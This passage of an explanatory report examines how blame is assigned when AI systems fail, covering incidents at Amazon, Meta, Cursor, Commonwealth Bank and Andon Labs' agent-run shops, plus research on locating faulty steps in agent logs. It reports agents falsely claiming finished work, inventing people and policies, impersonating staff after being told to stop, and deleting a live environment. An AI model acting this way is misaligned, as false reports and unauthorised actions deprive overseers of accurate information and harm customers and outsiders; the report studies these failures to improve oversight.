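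The access explanation also leaves out what the engineers meant to allow. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, distinguishes permitting individual operations from authorising their result. An engineer can approve every step an agent takes without agreeing to the outage those steps cause.

Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, argued in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Amazon blames its engineers to protect its AI products. He praised AWS for usually admitting its failures, but couldn't recall it ever demanding a newspaper correction over a routine outage. Amazon could answer that routine outages seldom produce false headlines. But it sells Kiro, an AI coding tool, so it has more to lose if people blame the AI than if they blame its engineers.

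Amazon's explanation of the wiki incident is harder to defend, because the same post said that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that an engineer had followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice. If the engineer would not have made the error without that advice, the advice was also a root cause, along with the old wiki page and the weak safeguards that let one mistake spread.

### Which repairs would reach the AI

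Several explanations of the same failure can all be true, so asking which is the real cause may not settle much, but each would lead to a different repair.

| Explanation | Repair it suggests | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AWS engineer's permissions were too broad | Narrow them and require peer review | Limits what it can do |
| Kiro chose a destructive solution | Test it on similar problems and retrain it, or make it ask before deleting anything | Changes what it does |
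| The Amazon engineer trusted wrong advice | Tell staff to check advice | None |
| The wiki page was out of date | Correct or remove the page | Changes what it reads on that subject |
| The tool gave old information as current | Make it show the date and source of its information | Changes all its answers |
| The Meta employee didn't check | Train staff to check | None |
| Meta's agent posted without approval | Block unapproved posts | Limits what it can do |
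| Meta's agent gave a wrong answer | Send the correction to the agent's developers | May change later answers |

Amazon's peer review counts as a corrective signal because it changes how the company uses AI. Amazon says only that it "addressed the issue" and updated internal guidance after the March incident. It doesn't say in its post whether anyone changed the tool.

Access controls also do little to prevent inflated reports. An agent needs only permission to send a message to write "all tests passed", whereas it needs unusual permissions to delete a live environment. A company that responds to every AI failure by narrowing permissions will prevent many wrong actions but not false reports.

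That leaves people to check the AI's work, and many don't always do so. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, in which 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer who said people were relying on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

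A company may also ask why its staff rely on these tools so much. Amazon had reportedly set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. In October 2026 it revised its guideline for software engineers, and Terkowitz (2026) said in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome matters most, not the choice of tool. That could ease pressure to use AI where it does poorly, although Amazon did not present the change as a response to the outages.

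Amazon does have a way to get corrections to an AI system. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a developer on the Kiro team, describes an agent that investigates alarms. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and includes it in every later session. The agent also amends the documentation that misled it, which is the repair the outdated wiki needed. Every claim it posts links to the query behind it, so a reader can check the claim without repeating the investigation. This is the team's own account of a product it sells, and it doesn't compare error rates before and after the corrections.

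Permissions can also be improved. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, wrote that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*. In December, only giving the agent fewer permissions than its operator would have helped, because the operator's own permissions were the problem. AWS has since announced a service that gives agents their own verifiable identities, as MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* reported. With these identities, an investigator could more easily tell an agent's actions from those of the engineer whose account it was using.

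### The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish used the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 to argue that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

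A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is now the standard example. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed.

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a feature meant to prevent needless braking delayed its response by one second. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking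 during automated driving and reduced the staff in each test car from two to one.

The NTSB found that Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages on another device. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

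The software itself could not be put on trial, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But the following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's term fits Vasquez only partly, because she could have watched the road but had no control over the one-second delay. It also fits the engineers at Amazon and Meta only partly, because they could have questioned an AI tool's output but had not designed the tool.

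Although Vasquez was blamed, the NTSB still traced the causes of the Uber crash, because it had the car's data and the authority to publish its findings. Uber removed the delay, left the factory braking on and went back to putting two people in its test cars. Amazon and Meta investigated their own incidents, and no outside body published what the AI tools had done.

### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. One drove, and the other could step in. The researchers varied which driver was human and which was a machine, and who made a mistake.

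When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to make shared-control cars safe. The result for shared mistakes is more relevant to false reports, because an AI system that writes an inflated report and an employee who accepts it without checking have both made a mistake. These experiments suggest that people will blame the AI less in such cases.

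In two other experiments, by contrast, people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers. For *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?* (2020), Hong, Wang and Lanz asked 284 people about a self-driving car accident. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that people took the difficulty of a situation into account but still blamed automated vehicles more. Both studies compared a machine driving alone with a person driving alone. People may judge AI harshly when it acts by itself but leniently when somebody was supposed to be watching it, as companies usually say is the case.

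Radiology is closer to office work, because a radiologist reads a scan and an AI system gives a second opinion. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had failed in a duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

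| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found the problem, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had been correct. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, this gave the radiologist little protection, and the small differences from using no AI were not statistically significant. So when a person accepts a machine's false all-clear, jurors may blame that person about as often as if there had been no machine. However, the study asked only about the radiologist, so jurors could not blame the software's maker.

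The last row suggests that telling jurors how often the AI's alarms are false can change their verdict. When told that half were false, jurors became much more forgiving in the brain bleed case and slightly more forgiving in the cancer case. In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the AI had again found a problem that the radiologist missed. About 75% of jurors sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, but about 53% did if the radiologist had also read it before seeing that result. Employees who expect blame therefore have a reason to record that they checked, which could lead to better checking or just more records of it.

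### Who learns from a failure

All of these experiments measured the opinions of people reading short stories, not whether blame leads anyone to work differently. KC, Staats and Gino studied that question in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), using ten years of records on 71 surgeons who performed about 6,500 operations with a new heart surgery technique. Surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but learned more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes.

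KC, Staats and Gino's proposed explanation is that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or circumstances, and other people's failures on what those people did. This is an inference, because the records show what happened to later patients, not what the surgeons were thinking. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had manipulated data in four other papers, which she denies.

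If the explanation is right, telling an AI tool's developers that a failure was "user error" is risky, because it attributes the failure to someone else. But organisations don't always behave like individual surgeons. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai studied companies and agencies that launch rockets into orbit, and found that they learned more from failures than from successes. Launch failures are expensive and conspicuous, and boards of inquiry often publish their findings, as NASA did after both Taurus crashes. Engineers outside Amazon and Meta can learn about these incidents only from a few company statements and what reporters could obtain.

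## Lost customers and shop losses

Like an engineer at another firm, customers see a company's failures from outside, but they can also take their money elsewhere. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding when a product gets worse. Customers can leave (*exit*), for example by cancelling a subscription, or complain (*voice*). Both responses show the company that something is wrong, but a customer who complains can also explain what the problem is.

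Lost customers alone are weak evidence of a false AI report, because some customers leave every month anyway. Suppose a software company has 10,000 subscribers and loses about 300 a month. Its support bot then gives a false answer that drives away another 20. If customers decide independently, the monthly total typically varies by about 17, so the extra 20 would look like a slightly bad month. But if five of those 20 write that they are leaving because of the same rule, and the company has no such rule, one employee could probably find the source in an afternoon.

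Hirschman also pointed out that the customers who care most about quality, whose complaints would have been the most useful, tend to leave first. When several companies sell equally poor products, unhappy customers may move from one to another. A firm might drop one AI system for overstating its work and switch to a second that does the same, while another firm makes the opposite switch, so both suppliers' sales would hold steady.

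It is hard to say how often companies learn why ordinary customers leave, because most of those customers don't give a reason and many of the available figures come from firms that sell customer-feedback software.

### An invented rule at Cursor

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI bot. According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor allowed one device per subscription "as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy.

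The user posted about the reply online, and other programmers took it as official. Several said they were cancelling their Cursor subscriptions because of the policy, according to a press report reposted in AI Global Tech's *An AI Customer Service Chatbot Made Up* (2025). The original poster said their workplace was "purging it completely". Fortune reported that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell acknowledged the error on Reddit within the week. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* reports that the company blamed a "hallucination", a plausible but false output from an AI model.

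Cursor's bot gave a false answer about a company rule, not an inflated report of finished work. Still, few business losses have been traced to an AI system's false statement as quickly. The statement was in writing, so customers could quote it. Cursor knew its own login policy, so it could check the statement without an investigation. The customers who left said why in public, where the company's founders would see it.

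An inflated report would have been harder to catch. If Sam had written that it had checked the user's account for break-ins and found none, when it had checked nothing, the user would have had the statement in writing but no reason to doubt it.

Cursor's ordinary channel for complaints had also failed. The user reported a real problem, the logouts, to the right place, but the bot there explained them as "expected behavior". If a customer believed the bot and quietly cancelled, Cursor would have seen only a lost subscription and a support request that appeared to have been answered. People at Cursor learned what was wrong only when users complained about the answer somewhere the bot didn't handle. The public cancellations therefore don't show how many customers Cursor lost because of the false answer. Some of those who left may also have done so because of the logouts alone.

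### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line. The bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist when necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The next month the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs and that it planned to replace 45 of them with the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

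The bank's managers justified the 45 job cuts by saying that the bot had reduced the number of calls. In *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the Finance Sector Union put the claimed reduction at 2,000 calls a week and complained that the bank had produced no evidence for it. The managers made this claim, and there is no sign that the bot had reported on its own performance, so the case involves no false report by an AI.

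Staff who answered the phones said calls were increasing. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that managers were offering overtime and had told team leaders to take calls. It brought a dispute before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, a few days before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the cuts. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving with a payment.

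iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank had also conceded that workloads had risen. Despite the union's victory, the bank did not say in either statement that the figure of 2,000 was wrong.

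The figure could even have been right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's staff answered 50,000 calls a week in May and 53,000 in July, but would have answered 55,000 in July without the bot. The bot would have spared the staff 2,000 calls a week, but cutting jobs would still have been a mistake because they were answering 3,000 more than in May.

Nicole McPherson, a union official, later gave a less favourable account of the bot in *An industry at risk*. She said it could not direct calls properly, and frustrated customers had to ring back repeatedly. If so, the bot was causing some of the extra calls. It could also have looked productive, because a customer who rang three times about one problem would have given it three calls to handle. The bank's call records could help show which account is more accurate, but the union says the bank refused to be open about them.

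It is also unclear whether the managers' claim fits the definition of an inflated report. Somebody at the bank was arranging overtime, which was evidence against the claim, but the managers who told the union about the 2,000 calls may not have seen that evidence.

The employees who exposed the problem were unusually well placed to do so. They heard the claim and answered the phones, their union could collect their accounts, and the bank had to answer to a tribunal. They also stood to lose their jobs. If the bank had used the same figure only in a presentation about its technology, they would have had much less reason to challenge it.

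McPherson says that the bank agreed to pause the rollout and has since begun to involve some teams before it makes AI-related changes. She also describes a new training programme for affected staff. These changes mainly concern how the bank treats its employees, but consulting staff earlier could also give managers better information. If call handlers hear a claim that call volumes are falling before managers act on it, they can tell managers that the phones are busier than ever.

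### Three businesses run by AI agents

Cursor and CBA each used AI for one part of a business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has given AI agents whole businesses to run, partly to find out how they fail.

The first was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop ran for about a month in 2025 and lost money.

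In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. By December 2025 the shop had expanded to New York and London and rarely had a loss-making week, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025).

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, in April 2026. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that the shop had $100,000 in backing and a three-year lease. The company also set up a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

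| Business | Reported income | Reported spending or result |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | – | A loss of over $200 |
| Office shop, second phase | $2,649.20 in part of one quarter | Few loss-making weeks |
| San Francisco store | – | $100,000 in backing; "significant financial losses" |
| Stockholm café | About $4,659 in two weeks | A $13,000 deposit; $106 wasted on delivery fees |

Some of these claims are weakly supported. The $200 comes from OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* and the "significant financial losses" from OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, both summaries written by an AI system. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) gives some support to the claim of significant losses, reporting that an employee complained that Luna was failing to make the store profitable. The café's income isn't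 profit. Its deposit was nearly three times its first two weeks' sales, but deposits are normally refundable, so it shouldn't count as a loss.

The $2,649.20 comes from a message that Seymour Cash sent to Claudius. Seymour Cash gave the gap between that sum and a $15,000 target as $12,287.25. The correct gap is $12,350.80. The error is only about $64 and probably did no harm, but it made the business look closer to its target than it was, and an owner might read this kind of progress report instead of the accounts.

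Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, is much more positive about the office shop. He told Fortune that six months after opening, the shop was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. He also thinks the agents do best in simple businesses and that the café and the store are messier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

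### What the agents got wrong in writing

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address, and it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team in its notes that never took place.

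None of these was clearly a report of finished work. The closest match came from Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, which about 25 Fortune journalists tested before a conference in June 2026. They asked it to buy supplies and flooded it with requests. Lichtenberg writes that Vendo lost track of several orders and noted that it had obtained items when it had not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

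Those notes may have been only for Vendo's own use, but an overseer who read them would have wrongly thought the shopping was done. Somebody was going to notice by the date of the conference. If Vendo had instead falsely recorded buying spare fire extinguishers for a cupboard, the error could have gone unnoticed until there was a fire.

Mona produced another near match when it applied to the Stockholm police for permission to put seats outside the café. It enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, though such a sketch implies that somebody has looked at the site. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, which says that the police sent the sketch back for revision. The police caught the problem before anyone put seats outside, and Mona eventually got the permit.

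Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it thought officials would answer a person faster. After it was told to stop, it did the same under a colleague's name. The emails gave a false sender but did not falsely report any work.

The reports about Luna are less certain. According to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, Luna falsely claimed to have signed leases and ordered products. A false claim to have placed an order would fully qualify as an inflated report. But the entry is another AI-generated summary, this time of press coverage, and it doesn't link any particular false claim to a sum of money.

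### Where the money went

| Loss or cost | What led to it | Known part played by an agent's false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Claudius quoted prices without research | None |
| Discounts and free goods | Customers talked Claudius into them | None |
| Any payments to the non-existent account | Claudius gave customers false details | Direct, but Anthropic gives no amount |
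| Last-minute orders for the Fortune conference | Vendo had noted items as bought | Direct, but Lichtenberg mentions no extra cost |
| $106 in delivery fees | Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours | None |
| Emergency grocery deliveries | Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times | None |
| Unsuitable or excess stock | Mona and Luna ordered badly | None |
| Police time spent on the sketch | Mona drew a street it had not seen | Direct, but the police bore the cost |
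| Rent and wages | Andon Labs took a lease and guaranteed its staff's pay | None |

Poor buying and pricing explain most of the reported losses. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the first shop's value to Claudius buying a large number of metal cubes, mostly a joke among Anthropic staff, and selling them for less than it had paid. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, as well as 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Luna ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

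The experiments' design also explains some of the losses. Anthropic's employees tried from the start to make Claudius misbehave, which few customers of an ordinary shop would do. Some also deceived it, including one who persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Andon Labs says that the café isn't a commercial venture, so a loss there may be a research expense. The San Francisco store's rent would be due even if Luna never made a false statement.

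Nobody has traced a known sum lost by these businesses to an agent's false statement. This doesn't show that the false statements were harmless, because people caught several of them before they could cause a loss. For example, a real employee of Andon Labs pointed out that Sarah did not exist. If Claudius had carried out its threat to change its restocking service, any higher fees from the new supplier would have gone into the accounts as an ordinary expense.

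The accounts also leave out problems caused for other people. Andon Labs says that when Mona made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. Willison objects that neither the suppliers nor the police had agreed to take part in the experiment, and thinks a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. A supplier who tired of the emails might stop supplying the café without explaining why.

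### Owners who read the messages

In the first phase, Claudius often promised customers low prices and unrealistically quick delivery. For the second, Anthropic instructed it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this change, which didn't depend on tracing a loss, among those that helped most, although it can't separate the effect from those of the newer models and tools. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

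Adding an AI manager, Seymour Cash, worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. An owner who tracked only discounts would have missed the losses from refunds and credits. Anthropic suggests that Cash shared Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same underlying model.

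Customers' complaints did not reliably help either. In the first phase, one employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of the customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The customer had used voice in Hirschman's sense, but, as at Cursor, the complaint went to the agent that had made the mistake. The complaint helped only because Anthropic's researchers were also reading the conversation.

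Anthropic and Andon Labs were looking for mistakes, so they went through the agents' private notes and overnight chats. Few owners would read that much. In one all-night exchange, the agents Cash and Claudius congratulated each other on "ultimate completion metrics" that included business prospects on four continents. Anthropic's staff found the exchange in the morning. The owner of a real chain of shops might have seen only a summary that one of the two agents wrote.

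People outside Andon Labs have asked for more than summaries. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, responds to someone who wanted logs separating Luna's decisions from those of humans. It says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and gives examples such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. This is an AI system's description of its own work, and a reader would need the logs to check it. It also isn't always obvious which decisions are Luna's alone. In August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss an employee for repeated lateness, but Andon Labs said that Luna had needed "a nudge from us" to reach a decision.

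Without the logs, even careful bookkeeping can fail to distinguish a false report from an ordinary mistake. Mona's missed deadlines led to expensive emergency deliveries, while Vendo's false notes led to a rush of orders the night before a conference. Both could appear in a shop's accounts as the same high delivery charge. To tell which had happened, the owner would have to compare the agent's notes with the orders it actually placed.

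## Finding the faulty step in an AI agent's log

The owner would have to read a shop agent's log, which can run to hundreds of entries, to compare the agent's notes with the orders it placed. Since 2025, researchers working on failure attribution have been testing whether AI models can read such logs and find the faulty step.

### What counts as the decisive error

Suppose three AI agents maintain the program that schedules a water company's pumps. They are about to install a new version of a calendar library, which is ready-made code for handling dates. Another firm wrote the library, and it fails on 29 February.

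| Step | Agent | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the tester to test the new library |
| 2 | Tester | Starts the tests; the test server replies "connection failed" |
| 3 | Tester | Reports "All tests passed" |
| 4 | Planner | Tells the installer to go ahead |
| 5 | Installer | Replaces the old library |
| 6 | Installer | Draws up the January schedule |
| 7 | Installer | Starts the February schedule; the program crashes |

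The failure began at step 3, where the tester wrote an inflated report that contradicts the server's message one line earlier. The planner's decision at step 4 was reasonable given that report. The crash at step 7 was the immediate cause of the failure, but asking for a February schedule was not a mistake.

Most later work starts from a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Write τ for the log, with Z(τ) = 1 if the task failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, let the later steps change accordingly, and call the new log τ′. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

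Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If a log contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

If step 3 in the example had read "The tests did not run" instead of "All tests passed", the planner would presumably have had the server repaired, the tests would have exposed the fault, and the company would have kept the old library. Step 3 is therefore a decisive error. Step 4 may be one too, if the planner should have asked to see the test results, but step 3 comes first.

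Now suppose a fourth agent on the same team wrote the faulty library, and its work appears in the log before the tests. Correcting that agent's code would also have prevented the crash, and the code comes earlier, so the faulty step under the definition is the coder's rather than the false report. That is the right answer for someone who wants to repair the library, but it doesn't explain how a faulty library got through testing.

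*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that suits the second purpose better. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the failure counts as avoidable until that agent misses it, so the faulty step would be the tester's. For pump 14, the 2025 definition would point to whatever let the seal wear out, while this rule would point to the February inspection.

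### The first results

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 labelled logs from 127 systems of AI agents. Each log records a failed attempt to answer a question that required work such as searching the web or reading files. Three specialists marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took them about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per log.

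The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps using three methods. The table gives averages over two sets of logs, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | How the model reads the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole log in one go | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | One entry at a time, stopping at the first apparent mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
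| Binary search | Chooses the half with the mistake, then halves it again | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | – | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log at once helped the model judge the agents' roles, but it did worse than chance at finding the faulty step. When it read one entry at a time, it could check details more easily but had to decide before seeing the rest of the log. The best accuracy at finding the step was less than three percentage points above random guessing. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and in logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, did not consistently do better.

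### Right agent, wrong step

Some later tests found an even wider gap between naming the right agent and naming the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Google model, Gemma 4B, on the longer Who&When logs. The model named the right agent in 17 of 28 logs (60.7%) and the right step in 2 (7.1%). In a test by Chen and colleagues, a model reading a programming agent's logs step by step named the right agent in 27 of 44 logs (61.4%) and the right step in 3 (6.8%).

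Part of the explanation is that a log has far fewer agents than steps. Suppose each log has 50 steps, and one agent takes 30 of them and makes the decisive error in 60% of logs. A judge that always names this agent, without reading the log, names the right agent 60% of the time. If it then picks one of the agent's 30 steps at random, it finds the right step 2% of the time.

A judge that reads the log can still blame the wrong step. *DeFA* (2026) describes a Who&When log in which one agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. A second agent overlooked an entry when comparing two rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The decisive error was at step 16, because the table was correct and the final step only passed on the mistake.

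Later steps can also look worse than the original error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *downstream contamination*. In one of its examples, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and spent much of the remaining log trying to recover. A judge that scores each step separately tends to pick one of the failed recoveries as the error. An inflated report may be especially easy to miss, because "All tests passed" looks less like a fault than a crash does.

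Identifying only the agent at fault does not help the water company with pump 14, because a single system did the whole inspection. It can help when a larger team of agents has failed many times. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in one system, although many of the judgments about individual failures were wrong. A developer who can repair only one agent could reasonably start with that one.

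### Progress since 2025

Newer models do much better, even without any special method. Zheng and colleagues directly asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to find the faulty step. The models identified it correctly in 43% to 52% of the shorter Who&When logs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones.

Other researchers have changed what the model reads. The program in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, looking for places where one agent handed work to another and for distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. It gives the model the connected steps in detail and a brief outline of the rest. In four main tests, this found the right step only 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more often than the best competing method in each, but it used 66% to 90% less text. Using less text makes tracing cheaper, so companies are more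 likely to examine ordinary failures.

Another approach is to train a model specifically for the task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model, was more accurate than larger models on Who&When. Its developers trained it on artificially produced failures. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) lists 3,400 training logs for a similar purpose. It leaves single-agent logs out of its main test because models already get nearly all of them right. Those logs come from Who&When Pro, a later collection of artificial failures that average under eight steps, so this high accuracy is weak evidence of how models would do on a long log from real work.

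Labelling steps by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to do without it:

- Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a program on 100 successful runs. It learns how a language model's internal representation of a run normally develops, then flags steps in a failed run that depart from the pattern. It ran 200 to 5,000 times faster than methods that question a language model.
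- Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used failed runs without marked steps. Their method, SOAP, gives each step a score for how unusual it looks. It then passes some of the suspicion back to the earlier steps on which a suspicious step drew. They did use some labelled logs to choose the settings.
- Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare two versions of one model, from before and after its training by reinforcement (rewarding good results). An action's score is proportional to log(p₂ ÷ p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the earlier and later versions give it. The step with the lowest score is the suspect. On the longer Who&When logs, this came close to AgenTracer.

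Zheng and colleagues also found that models hold more information about the faulty step than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Gemma 4B as it read each log. The classifier found the right step in 6 of the 28 longer logs (21.4%), while Gemma's own answers found it in 2. Training the classifier required labelled steps, but the result suggests that some wrong answers come from how a model uses what it has read.

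The faulty step remains difficult to find in longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In the typical log, 48 more steps followed the original error. In one run, an agent planning a trip read the nightly price of lodging as the price for two nights. Later steps checked the budget and corrected a different mistake, but left the lodging total wrong. Someone who saw only that the agents had checked and corrected the budget would have trusted it too much.

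Five existing methods found the right step in 2.8% to 13.2% of these logs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method, RCTA, found it in 24.1%. RCTA first collects suspicious steps from summaries of the log, then compares each step with the instruction that led to it, to decide whether the agent made a new mistake or followed a bad instruction. RCTA named the right role in 51.1% of cases. Always naming the role most often at fault in each source of logs would have been right in 40.3%.

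| Method | Right step, shorter Who&When logs | Right step, longer Who&When logs | Right step, LongRCA Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% | – |
| Five newer models, asked directly | 43–52% | 25–39% | – |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% | – |
| CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8% | 29.3% | 23.6% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | – |
| RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | – | 24.1% |

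Small differences in this table mean little because Luo and colleagues gave their models the correct answers to the Who&When questions, while Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did not, and because some results rest on a few dozen logs. The improvement since 2025 is much too large for these factors to explain. But the methods still miss the decisive step in about half of the short logs and three-quarters of the longest ones.

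### What a fuller log adds

Some of the early failures were due to incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. In the pump-scheduling example, such a log would include "All tests passed" but might omit the server's "connection failed", so nobody could tell from it that the report was false. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed because of these missing inputs.

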